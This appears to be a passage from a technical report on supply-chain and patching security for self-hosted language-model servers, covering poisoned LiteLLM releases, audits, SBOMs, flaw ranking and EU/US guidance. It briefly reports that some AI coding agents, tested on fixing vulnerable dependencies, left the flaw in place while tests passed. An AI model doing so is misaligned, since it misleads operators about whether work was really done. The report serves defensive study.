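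Attestations would probably not have stopped the October release, because they record which system built a package, and LiteLLM's own system did build this one. LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. Signatures on models have the same limitation. Comparing the package with the public source code would have exposed the March versions and probably the October one too, since its code came from another repository. Few operators could make this comparison by hand within two hours, but a company could run it automatically before a package enters its mirror.

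### Secrets on build machines

The simplest precaution for LiteLLM in March would have been to keep its publishing credential out of the step that ran Trivy, so that the malicious scanner could not steal it. LiteLLM's users could have limited their losses in the same way, by keeping credentials off machines that didn't need them. A machine that only tests code rarely needs the company's OpenAI key or an administrator's cloud credentials. Restricting that machine's outgoing connections would also help, as it does for an inference server.

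An audit for known flaws would not have helped, because the advisory for the March versions appeared at 16:15 UTC, about three hours after PyPI quarantined them. After that, audits could find machines that still had the malware.

| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with checksums | Effective, unless someone updated it during the attack | The same; containers needed a fixed digest |
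| Cooldown of a day or more | Effective | Effective for packages; containers needed their own delay |
| Mirror with approved versions only | Effective | Effective, if it also covered containers |
| Trusted publishing | Probably effective, with the old credential deleted | Ineffective |
| Required attestations | Effective, if LiteLLM had already published them | Probably ineffective |
| Fewer secrets on build machines | Could have prevented the attack and reduced users' losses | Would have given the attacker fewer access tokens and reduced users' losses |
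| Audit for known flaws | Ineffective before the advisory | Ineffective until someone reported the malware |

The example company should start with the lock file, cooldown and mirror, which any company that installs LiteLLM can adopt by itself. Trusted publishing and attestations depend on the package's developers.

### Other AI packages and invented names

Attackers had combined these methods before. In December 2024 they got a cryptocurrency miner into official releases of Ultralytics, the image-recognition library, by putting commands in the name of a code branch, which the project's build system ran. The developers removed the malicious versions, but within days the attackers published more using a PyPI credential that was still valid. Having fewer dependencies is also a defence. When attackers poisoned a release of the `mistralai` package in May 2026, the attack did not affect LiteLLM,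 because it contacts the AI company Mistral directly over the web and does not use the package.

The most recent case is Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. In November 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions on PyPI that looked for cloud and build-system credentials (Markovic, 2026, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*). These versions too ran when Python started, according to *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026). PyPI describes the general pattern as a cycle in which attackers use credentials stolen from one project's developers to poison the next project.

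Most malware on PyPI is uploaded as a new package, which is simpler than compromising an existing one. The name often resembles that of a popular package. Coding assistants also sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models in 2024 and found that at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models, and 21.7% of those recommended by open models, were invented. When they repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names appeared in all ten attempts, so attackers can predict which ones to register.

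Those models are long out of date, and an assistant that can search PyPI can check whether a name exists, so the rates for current assistants may be very different. But checking that a name exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered it. A cooldown also fails if the attacker's package is more than three days old, and a lock file records whichever package was chosen, even if it is the wrong one. The mirror with an approved list is the best protection here, because a person has to review an unfamiliar name before the package can be installed. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so its staff can't examine each one closely.

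### Replacing credentials after a compromise

Anyone who ran a poisoned version should assume that the attackers have every credential the machine could read. LiteLLM suggests checking for the March versions with `pip show litellm`. But pip is itself a Python program, so on a machine with version 1.82.8 this command could start the malware again. It is safer to search for the files without starting Python:

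```
sudo find / \( -name litellm_init.pth -o -name cook.pth \) 2>/dev/null
```

According to Cornelißen, the October file is `cook.pth`. The search won't detect version 1.82.7, which had no such file, so operators also need to check installation logs, build logs and container images for all three version numbers.

The operator should then disconnect the machine, save its disk and use a clean computer to replace the credentials, as for a compromised Ollama server. The most urgent to replace are those that can create other credentials, such as an administrator's cloud account or the master key of a gateway. The example company would replace LiteLLM's master key, its OpenAI and Anthropic keys, the database password, the callers' keys, and any cloud credentials and SSH keys on the machine. It would then build a new machine, because deleting the `.pth` file leaves the background service in place.

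Creating a new key does not disable the old one. LiteLLM's developers knew in May that they had to revoke an exposed key and still missed it, so operators should keep a list of old credentials and confirm that each one no longer works. They should also look for accounts and keys that a thief may have created, since these keep working after the stolen credential is revoked. They should check usage records back to the time of installation, because by October's timetable the attackers may have begun using the credentials the same day.

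## Known-vulnerable dependencies and the practice of patching

Most flaws in packages are honest mistakes, unlike the poisoned LiteLLM releases, which an audit for known flaws could not have stopped. An audit is the usual way to find which accidental flaws a server contains, but its list is incomplete and often too long to deal with at once, so operators also need to know what it leaves out and what to patch first.

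### How an audit works

An audit tool first works out every package that the program installs and the exact version of each, a step called resolving the dependencies. It then looks up each name and version in an advisory database such as OSV, whose records list the affected versions, and reports any matches, usually with the first corrected version. For BadHost, the tool would report a gateway that has Starlette 1.0.0 and pass one that has 1.0.1. It compares only package names and version numbers and does not examine the code.

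`pip-audit` checks a Python installation for packages with known vulnerabilities. Container scanners such as Trivy check a whole image, including the operating-system packages. It is better to audit the finished image than the project's lock file, because the two may contain different versions. The audit should run every day, even if nothing on the server has changed, because the vulnerability database changes. It should also run in a step that has no access to credentials, because attackers once turned Trivy itself into malware.

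### Code that an audit misses

Dependency auditing tools look up packages by name, so they can't identify a file that a developer copied from another project. For example, SGLang's copy of vLLM's vulnerable messaging code would not match a record about vLLM. Advisory databases also don't list models, so these tools won't flag a poisoned model or a chat template with a hidden instruction.

An audit of the container image also can't show which GPU driver the host has, because the driver runs in the host's operating-system kernel, outside the container. Every container on the machine shares that driver. Operators have to check its version on each machine and follow the driver maker's security bulletins.

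Compiled libraries are the hardest dependencies to audit. A Python package for reading video may contain its own copy of FFmpeg, a large open-source collection of media decoders. The audit tool identifies the Python package by name but does not detect the FFmpeg inside it. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) found such libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages, but their flaws can affect 28% of packages through dependencies.

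Some tools search inside packages, but they often get wrong whether a copy is vulnerable. Linux distributions repair old versions of a library without changing its main version number, a practice called backporting. A copy that Red Hat has repaired can therefore look like the flawed original. In a test of four tools on 217 library files, at most a third of each tool's alarms were correct. One of the tools, the widely used cve-bin-tool, could identify only 92 of the files.

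The researchers' own tool, PyXSieve, hashes a library's executable code, which packaging leaves unchanged, and looks up the hash in a database of past Linux packages. If it finds no match, it treats the library as built from source and calls the library's version function. PyXSieve raised no false alarms in the test and missed 4 of 777 flaws. That result overstates its accuracy, because the correct answers for 188 of the 217 files came from its own hash lookup. Better evidence comes from a separate manual check of 97 libraries, in which PyXSieve was right every time.

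The table gives some of the results, each for one chosen flaw in the library.

| Library | Packages that bundle it | Vulnerable, judging by version number | Vulnerable, allowing for backported fixes | Can reach the flawed function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 241 | 179 | 102 | 6 |
| curl (downloads) | 67 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| PCRE2 (text search) | 70 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| FFmpeg (audio and video) | 53 | 18 | 17 | 3 |

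Developers nearly always build FFmpeg from source, so backporting makes little difference and most of the alarms about it are real. Media decoders also handle files that callers send, which made the video flaw in vLLM's copy of OpenCV dangerous. PyAV is a Python package that contains FFmpeg, and its versions up to 15.1.0 had the flaw listed in the table. Alexopoulos and colleagues found 107 projects that required a vulnerable version of PyAV, and 57 of these could reach the flawed function. They reported ten cases to the projects' developers, none of whom had yet fixed the problem.

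### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a program. An operator can produce one for every image and, when a flaw becomes public, search the inventories instead of the servers. In May 2026, a company with these inventories could have found all its copies of Starlette within minutes, including the one inside the vLLM image. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) names SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags as the main formats.

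An inventory leaves out any component that the tool generating it misses. Many Python developers use auditwheel to copy compiled libraries into their packages. Since September 2025 it has been able to write a software bill of materials (SBOM), but it lists only libraries that came from a Linux distribution. Alexopoulos and colleagues could match only 2 of the 53 copies of FFmpeg to a distribution's package, so auditwheel's SBOMs would leave out nearly all of the others.

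An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets, with details such as licences, base models and known limitations. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out that analysing software dependencies alone cannot detect poisoned training data. An AI bill of materials can't detect it either, but if someone later discovers that a dataset is poisoned, these inventories can show which models used it.

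That requires the inventory to name the dataset, and most inventories do not. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The inventories averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. About 73% named a licence and 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were meaningful. Some fields, such as intended use, were empty in every inventory. The tool that collected the information is probably more responsible for this than the publishers, since many of them do describe the intended use on the model's page.

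The example company would get more from a short record of its own that lists, for each server, the image's digest and SBOM, the driver version, the model's exact revision, hashes of the weights and chat template, and vLLM's startup options. The options matter because several of vLLM's flaws affect only servers with a certain feature enabled.

### How language-model projects handle known flaws

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, studied 52 open-source language-model projects on GitHub. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who tested model scanners.) They counted 482 packages in the projects' import statements, including 94 from Python's standard library. They then collected 890 published flaws in these packages from the security company Snyk's database.

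Half of the flaws were published more than 56.2 months after the first affected release. The corresponding figure in an earlier study of Python packages in general was 39 months. However, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 flaws (71%), so the 56.2-month figure mostly describes three packages that the example company's installation doesn't need. TensorFlow is an older alternative to PyTorch, Django is for building websites, and Ansible is for administering servers.

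Thirty-three of the projects listed their dependencies in files, and 25 of these (75.8%) permitted at least one vulnerable version. This figure overstates the danger somewhat, because the researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. A file that specifies `transformers>=4.28` would count as vulnerable, although a new installation normally gets the latest release. Exact versions are a better test, and 19.8% of those were vulnerable. Work by Alexopoulos and colleagues suggests a similar rate for Python more widely. About 21% of the projects that depend on Pillow, the usual library for opening images, required a version with a known flaw.

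Liu and colleagues found merged security changes in only 9 of the 52 projects (17.3%). They searched by keyword before checking the results by hand, so they would have missed routine updates whose descriptions did not mention security. Of the 100 changes they found, 79 updated a dependency. Half of these updates came within 11 days of the release of a clean version, and the slowest took 502 days. These times exclude projects that never updated.

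On average, the repositories date from 2021, and many contain research code that accompanied a new model. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the flaws through these projects. The study is therefore a poor guide to inference engines, which can respond faster (LMCache fixed its pickle flaw within nine days of disclosure). It is more relevant to an operator who deploys code from a model's repository on a server, because that code may have no maintainer.

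### More flaws than anyone can patch one by one

By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for the year (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate count the next morning was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new CVEs with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). Part of the increase comes from better record-keeping, because VulnCheck has been assigning numbers to a backlog of older flaws that never had one (CIS, *Security Stagflation*).

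Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at a steady 1.4% or so. CyberScoop reports a 2025 figure of 422 out of more than 40,000, or about 1%. Google's researchers counted far fewer, 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they are probably all too low.

A small share of a long list can still be a problem. Suppose that an audit reports 200 flaws and that each has a 1.4% chance of being among those that attackers use. The chance that at least one of them is would be

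1 − 0.986^200 ≈ 94%.

This assumes that the flaws are independent and typical, which is only roughly true. It shows why an operator can postpone fixing most of the listed flaws but can't ignore them.

The time available to patch also varies widely. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median delay between a flaw's publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But attackers had used about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, and the LMDeploy decoy was first attacked within about 12 hours of a prominent advisory. VulnCheck also lists AI gateways among the newer targets.

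Developers cannot repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives researchers access to its models to search for flaws in important software. The project's public ledger contained 5,276 valid and distinct flaws in early November 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had gone to the software's maintainers, and 193 were still waiting. Maintainers also spend time on incorrect reports. The developer of the download tool curl examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

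These figures come from VulnCheck, which draws a harsher conclusion than they support. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. The ledger may also lag behind the repairs. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck itself counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. Still, there is clearly a queue. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

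A flaw that is still in this queue usually has no public record, so an audit can't report it, and only measures such as isolation protect against it. Once fixes are released, the operator's work may grow more slowly than the number of flaws fixed. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) observes that each release now fixes more flaws but that organisations do not ship updates more often. Installing a release takes about the same amount of work whether it fixes three flaws or thirty.

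### Ranking four flaws

Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* for prioritizing vulnerabilities by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact, not by severity score alone. Exposure means who can get input to the flawed code. Operators can check for evidence of exploitation in the known-exploited lists that CISA and VulnCheck publish, though a flaw's absence from a list does not prove that it is safe to delay patching.

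For flaws without known attacks, teams can consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates each day how likely attackers are to try to exploit each CVE within the next 30 days. The estimate covers the internet as a whole, so a flaw in an uncommon engine can have a low score and still be dangerous to the few people who run that engine.

It also matters whether the program ever runs the flawed code. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 3,831 projects that required a vulnerable version of another package and found that only 312 (8%) could reach the flawed function. Most of the projects that couldn't reach it depended on one package, Pillow, whose flaw was reachable in only 104 of 3,424 projects. Among the other 407 projects, 208 could reach the flaw, or about half. The analysis can also miss function calls that a Python program chooses at run time, so an operator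 can move an apparently unreachable flaw down the list but shouldn't delete it.

Suppose the example company last upgraded in the autumn of 2025. Its servers run vLLM 0.11.0, its gateway includes an old version of Starlette, and employees reach the gateway over the internet.

| Rank | Flaw | Who can reach it | Does the company use the code? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BadHost in the gateway (CVE-2026-48710) | Anyone on the internet | Yes | Patch or disconnect the same day |
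| 2 | Embeddings in vLLM (CVE-2025-62164) | Employees with keys, if the gateway forwards embeddings | No, but callers may be able to send them | Block embeddings now and upgrade within a week or two |
| 3 | Key bypass in vLLM (CVE-2026-48746) | Only the gateway, if the firewall works | Yes | Test the firewall, then fix in the same upgrade |
| 4 | Video decoder in vLLM (CVE-2026-22778) | Nobody, because the model reads only text | No | Fix in the same upgrade |

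Ranking by severity score would almost reverse this order. The video flaw scores 9.8, CERT.UG gave the key bypass 9.1, and the official score for BadHost is 6.5. BadHost comes first because attackers have used it and the gateway holds the company's provider keys. The key bypass is the same Starlette flaw in vLLM, where it ranks lower because fewer people can reach it. If attackers were reported to be using one of the other three flaws, that flaw would move up.

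Upgrading to vLLM 0.30.0, for instance, would fix all three of the engine's flaws. The ranking therefore doesn't reduce the number of vLLM upgrades the company needs, but it shows that the company must fix the gateway without waiting for that upgrade and should block one feature in the meantime.

### Why a version change costs so much

Replacing one library on a GPU server can force several other changes, whereas on an ordinary web server it often takes minutes. vLLM requires an exact version of PyTorch, each build of PyTorch needs certain versions of NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, and those libraries need a recent enough driver. A one-line fix in vLLM can therefore require a new driver, and replacing the driver interrupts every program using the machine's GPUs.

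A new version may also use more memory. An extra 4 GB on each of the company's sixteen GPUs would take up 64 GB, nearly a fifth of the 342 GB available for the KV cache, so the service could handle fewer long requests at once. Speed and the model's answers may change too, and operators usually find these changes only by testing.

Large services run many copies of a model and can upgrade them one at a time. The example company has only one copy, which fills both servers, so upgrading it interrupts the service. Reading the model's 810 GB of weights at 2 GB per second alone takes almost seven minutes, and any mistake means loading them again. Renting a second pair of servers avoids the interruption. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, the pair's sixteen GPUs would cost $1,152 a day, which is affordable for an occasional upgrade but not as a permanent reserve.

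Some operators copy only the corrected lines into their old version. This is quick, but they then have to maintain the change themselves, and their audit tool will keep reporting the flaw because the version number stays the same. Regular upgrades are usually the better choice. A company that moves to a new release every month or two needs only a small upgrade when an urgent fix arrives, whereas upgrading from vLLM 0.11.0 to 0.30.0 changes many things at once.

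### A patch procedure for a GPU service

1. Follow the advisories and release notes of each project, not just the central databases. Central records can lag by days or months, as they did for LMDeploy and Ollama.

2. If outsiders or customers can reach the flaw, apply a stopgap the same day. Switch off the affected feature or filter requests at the gateway. For the embeddings flaw, the gateway should forward only the request fields that the company uses, which is safer than blocking one field by name. Then send a harmless request of the blocked kind to confirm that the gateway refuses it. Disconnect the service if no stopgap works.

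3. Build a new image from the lock file and change as few versions as possible. If a cooldown delays the fix, make an exception for that release only. Don't upgrade packages inside a running container, because the old versions return when somebody starts a new container from the same image. Audit the new image to confirm that it contains the corrected version.

4. Test answers and speed with requests like those the service normally receives. Rounding alone can change the wording, so use questions with known answers and look closely at any that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Include the longest permitted prompt and every adapter. Measure the time to the first token with the usual number of callers, and check again that the server refuses requests without a key.

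5. Release the new version to a few servers first. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, then 3,000 requests give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3000). The example company can easily run a second gateway for a few employees. For the engine, it can test on rented servers, or upgrade at night while LiteLLM sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, provided that it is willing to send those prompts outside the company.

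6. Keep the old image, its settings and the old driver's installer, so that you can go back. The old image still has the flaw, so leave the stopgap in place until the new version has run well for several days. Some parts, such as LMCache's server and its workers, may have to go back together.

7. Check for incomplete fixes a week later and again after a month. The developers of vLLM and LMDeploy have both had to repair a flaw more than once. Look for new advisories about the same function, not just the same CVE number. If nobody has missed the feature that the stopgap turned off, leave it off.

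## What developers report and what official guidance requires

A patch procedure works only if someone is responsible for following it and has time to do so. Researchers have asked machine-learning developers about both, but mostly in connection with attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning its training data. There are few recent surveys of people who run inference servers, and none of the studies below included questions about how quickly they patch.

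### Whose job is it?

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, held 90-minute interviews with 21 people who build or supply data for machine-learning models. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork with a job offer that did not mention security, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people interested in the subject. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place.

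Several interviewees said that nobody in their company was responsible for protecting models. Others assumed it was a job for the security team, the web developers or the company's owner. Their security training covered passwords and phishing. They wanted defences built into the libraries they already used, but none knew of any. One said that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals", which left no time for security.

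The study excluded attacks that ordinary security measures can stop, so it offers little evidence about API keys or patching. But unclear responsibility is probably at least as harmful in those areas. If the data scientists choose vLLM and the IT department maintains the machines, each may expect the other to watch for flaws in Starlette.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They recruited through their own contacts and by direct message in online communities, including one for a tool that tests models against attacks, so their sample may be more interested in security than most practitioners are. Even so, when asked about their most pressing security problems, participants named ordinary ones, such as access control and vulnerable packages, 35 times, and attacks on models 21 times.

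Twenty-four of the 139 respondents said someone or something had got around one of their AI systems. Five described an attack on a model, six a data breach, and four an ordinary attack such as cryptocurrency mining. The other nine answers were too vague to classify. The numbers are small and predate most companies' use of language models, but the ordinary attacks resemble those that decoy servers record today.

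Some organisations expected their suppliers to deal with the problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews at 28 organisations, quotes one that used machine learning as an online service and expected the provider to make it robust. A company that hosts its own model has no such provider. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sought agreement among 272 experts, the consensus was that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. One participant objected that this "doesn't reflect reality". The objection is a good one for serving systems, because most of the flaws described in earlier sections were in software that the model's developer did not write.

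### Recent surveys on reuse and updates

In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use models from there in their own applications (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). They e-mailed people with public addresses, and about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users they contacted took part. Those who replied may well be more conscientious than those who didn't.

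Participants could choose their main worries about reusing a model, up to three from a list of eleven. Among publishers, 22.0% chose security flaws in the weights or code, as did 18.9% of users. These shares are close to average, since publishers chose an average of 2.4 worries and users 2.2, which works out to about 22% and 20% per worry. Users' most common worry was that a model would perform worse than its publisher claimed (42.1%).

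Few participants looked closely at the models they built on. To verify a base model, 60% of publishers and 40% of users relied on the hub's labels and descriptions, while 24% of publishers and 14.7% of users inspected the weights or did a manual audit. If they suspected a flaw in a base model, both groups mostly tested how their own model or application behaved. Such a test might reveal a bias, but not a malicious pickle file that still produces a working model. About 64% of the publishers who answered the question said that deadlines often or always kept them from documenting a model fully.

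The recent evidence on training is indirect. The review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) counts more than 120 papers in which people lacked the expertise for their responsible AI work, a field that includes fairness and privacy as well as security. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), one practitioner could not assure clients that the company's AI systems were secure because the company could not verify its suppliers' security.

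The best accounts of dependency updates come from outside machine learning. At an industry meeting recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), practitioners described keeping up with patches as potentially overwhelming. They required bills of materials from suppliers but had no clear way to use them. *VulnBump* (2026) cites an analysis of 306 automated update proposals that developers of Java projects had discussed and then rejected, and in 51.3% of them the developers were concerned about incompatibility. Developers of GPU services have more reason for that concern than developers of most Java projects, because their versions of PyTorch, CUDA and drivers have to match.

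AI coding agents can take over some of this work, but someone has to check the result. *VulnBump* tested agents on repairing vulnerable dependencies and found that they were about equally good at producing a project that built and passed its tests, but differed in whether they had removed the flaw. Some left the vulnerable version in place, which makes it easy to keep the tests passing.

Measurements of real projects broadly match what developers report. Interviewees said that security was nobody's job, and Liu and colleagues found few language-model projects that had merged security changes. Projects that did update vulnerable packages often did so quickly, so never updating may be a bigger problem than updating slowly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP tool servers and found that 91.8% had no OAuth, a common login standard. More than 40% of the confirmed servers were gone about three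 days later, which suggests that many were hurried experiments. However, the surveys and measurements cover different people, so comparing them can't show whether anyone's answers were accurate.

### Advice, a standard and a law

The official document closest to the example company's situation is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with six other agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It advises organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own machines or in a private cloud. Its intended readers are defence contractors and owners of national security systems, so some of the advice, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, is excessive for a small company that runs a public model.

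Two later American documents are also voluntary. In July 2024 the standards agency NIST published SP 800-218A, which adapts NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI. It is mainly for organisations that build models and AI systems. In May 2025 several of the agencies behind the earlier 2024 guidance added advice on protecting the data that AI systems use.

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it too. The standard has 13 principles, as did the April 2025 version, which ETSI (2025) divided into 72 items that an organisation can track. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the requirements bind only those who have agreed to follow the standard, for instance in a contract.

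The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is law and covers manufacturers, meaning those who commercially supply hardware or software in the EU under their own name. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the duty to report exploited flaws took effect on September 11, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026).

| Subject | Advice: NSA | Voluntary standard: ETSI | Legal duty for manufacturers: Cyber Resilience Act |
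|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the API | Authenticate callers, check their permissions and encrypt connections | Developers who offer an API to outsiders "shall" protect it; rate limits are an example | Protection against unauthorised access, from December 2027 |
| Model files | Inspect and scan them in a separate zone; check signatures and checksums | Developers "shall" publish hashes; operators "shall" justify using poorly documented models | No rule specific to model files |
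| Components | Evaluate the supply chain of outside models and data | Developers and operators "shall" keep an inventory | A bill of materials, from December 2027 |
| Patches | Follow hardware makers' notices and install their patches | Developers "shall" provide patches "where possible" | Fixes without delay during the support period, from December 2027 |
| Attacks and flaws | Detect incidents and be able to cut off connections | Both "shall" publish a disclosure policy and keep an incident plan | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents, since September 2026 |

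### Who has to report a flaw

*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A manufacturer that learns of one in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available, according to the European Commission's guide *Cyber Resilience Act*. The same first two deadlines apply to severe incidents. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, although Brombach calls it a public report. ENISA was launching the shared reporting platform on the day the reporting duty began, according to Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026).

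The example company has no duty under this law while it runs vLLM only for its own employees, because it does not supply a product. If it sold a program that included vLLM, it would have to report exploited flaws in vLLM as well. Other laws can still apply to a company that only runs a service. For example, a leak of users' prompts may be a personal-data breach, which EU data-protection law generally requires companies to report within 72 hours.

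The Act would not have helped with the slow disclosure of Bleeding Llama in Ollama. Nobody had reported attacks when Cyera told the developers about the flaw, so there would have been no exploited vulnerability to report. The reporting duty more likely covers LiteLLM's poisoned version 1.107.0. Attackers published it on October 21, 2026, after the duty had begun, and the Act counts the introduction of malicious code into a product as a severe incident. The versions poisoned in March came too early. The company behind LiteLLM has paying customers, so it is probably a manufacturer under the Act if it supplies them in the EU.

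Even a company that wants to comply may not be able to answer the basic questions in time. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security vendor Finite State: "The biggest obstacle isn't paperwork, it's visibility." He says many companies have no accurate inventory of the software in their products. Security vendors have a commercial interest in this claim, but the incomplete inventories described earlier support it.

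### Items an outsider could check

Auditors can easily check a date or a published file, but two of them could reasonably disagree about whether a company had followed an instruction to "secure the supply chain." The table shows how easily some of the main items can be checked and what supports each one.

| Item | Could an outsider check it? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish hashes of model files | Yes | Sound reasoning: any change to a file changes its hash |
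| Publish a way to report flaws | Yes | Cases in which reports went unanswered, as with LMDeploy |
| Report exploited flaws within 24 hours | Yes, from the time of the notification, though not when the company first knew | Political and expert judgement |
| Authenticate callers | Only by testing every function | Decoys and real break-ins |
| Scan models before use | Yes, but a clean result proves little | Laboratory tests, which favour restricted loading |
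| Manage the risk of functions nobody needs | Partly | Flaws such as the one in vLLM's video decoder |
| Train staff in AI security | Attendance only | Expert judgement |

A team can meet the authentication requirement as worded and still be exposed. A company whose vLLM server required a key in early 2026 had followed the NSA advice, yet a request with a malformed header could get past the check. The requirement would be more useful if it included the test described earlier, in which a program calls every function without a key.

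Patching is the weakest part of the guidance. The NSA document has a heading "Update and patch regularly", but the only item under it is about evaluating a new version of the model before deploying it. Advice on hardware patches comes elsewhere, and neither the agencies nor ETSI give a deadline. CISA's list of exploited flaws, by contrast, set a two-week deadline for fixing BadHost, although that was still slow for a server open to the internet.

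ETSI's requirement on unneeded functions deserves more attention. Its example is a model that accepts several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. An operator who had turned off unused video input would have been safe from the vLLM video flaw before anyone discovered it.

Neither document includes measurements of how well its recommendations work. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because both draw on earlier British-led guidelines for secure AI development. The NSA guidance expands on those guidelines, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* lists them as a basis for the ETSI standard. The case for training in particular rests on judgement. Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks on models were more concerned about them, but the study did not measure whether their systems were safer.

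### The burden on volunteers

Much of the serving stack depends on packages that volunteers maintain. Starlette's maintainer complained that the auditors who found BadHost initially gave volunteers about a month to respond. A legal deadline of 24 hours would be much harder to meet. When the Cyber Resilience Act was a draft, open-source organisations, including the Python Software Foundation, objected that it could make them responsible for code that other people sell.

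Lawmakers changed the text in response. The final Act does not cover open-source software that its developers supply without commercial activity, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it. Foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use have lighter duties, and authorities cannot fine them. Small companies must report exploited flaws like other manufacturers, but authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

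The ETSI standard is less clear. Its definition of a developer covers individuals and open-source models. It states only that some provisions are "less applicable" to systems with open-source models and leaves the details to a separate guide. The standard is voluntary, so volunteers can ignore it, but companies whose customers demand compliance may still contact them.

The exemptions address the legal objection better than the practical one, because manufacturers must still check the components they use and may find it easiest to send the maintainer a questionnaire. Supporters of the Act can point out that it also requires manufacturers to report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer, and to share the fix if they have written one. These reports and fixes could save maintainers work if the reports are more accurate than many of those curl's developer received.

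Operators have a fair complaint too, since the BadHost patch took nearly three months to be released. But the example company has no contract with Starlette's maintainers, so it can't hold them to a deadline. It can keep a stopgap ready, test proposed fixes, or help pay for the work. Outside funders paid for the audit that found BadHost, but volunteers still had to review and release the fix.
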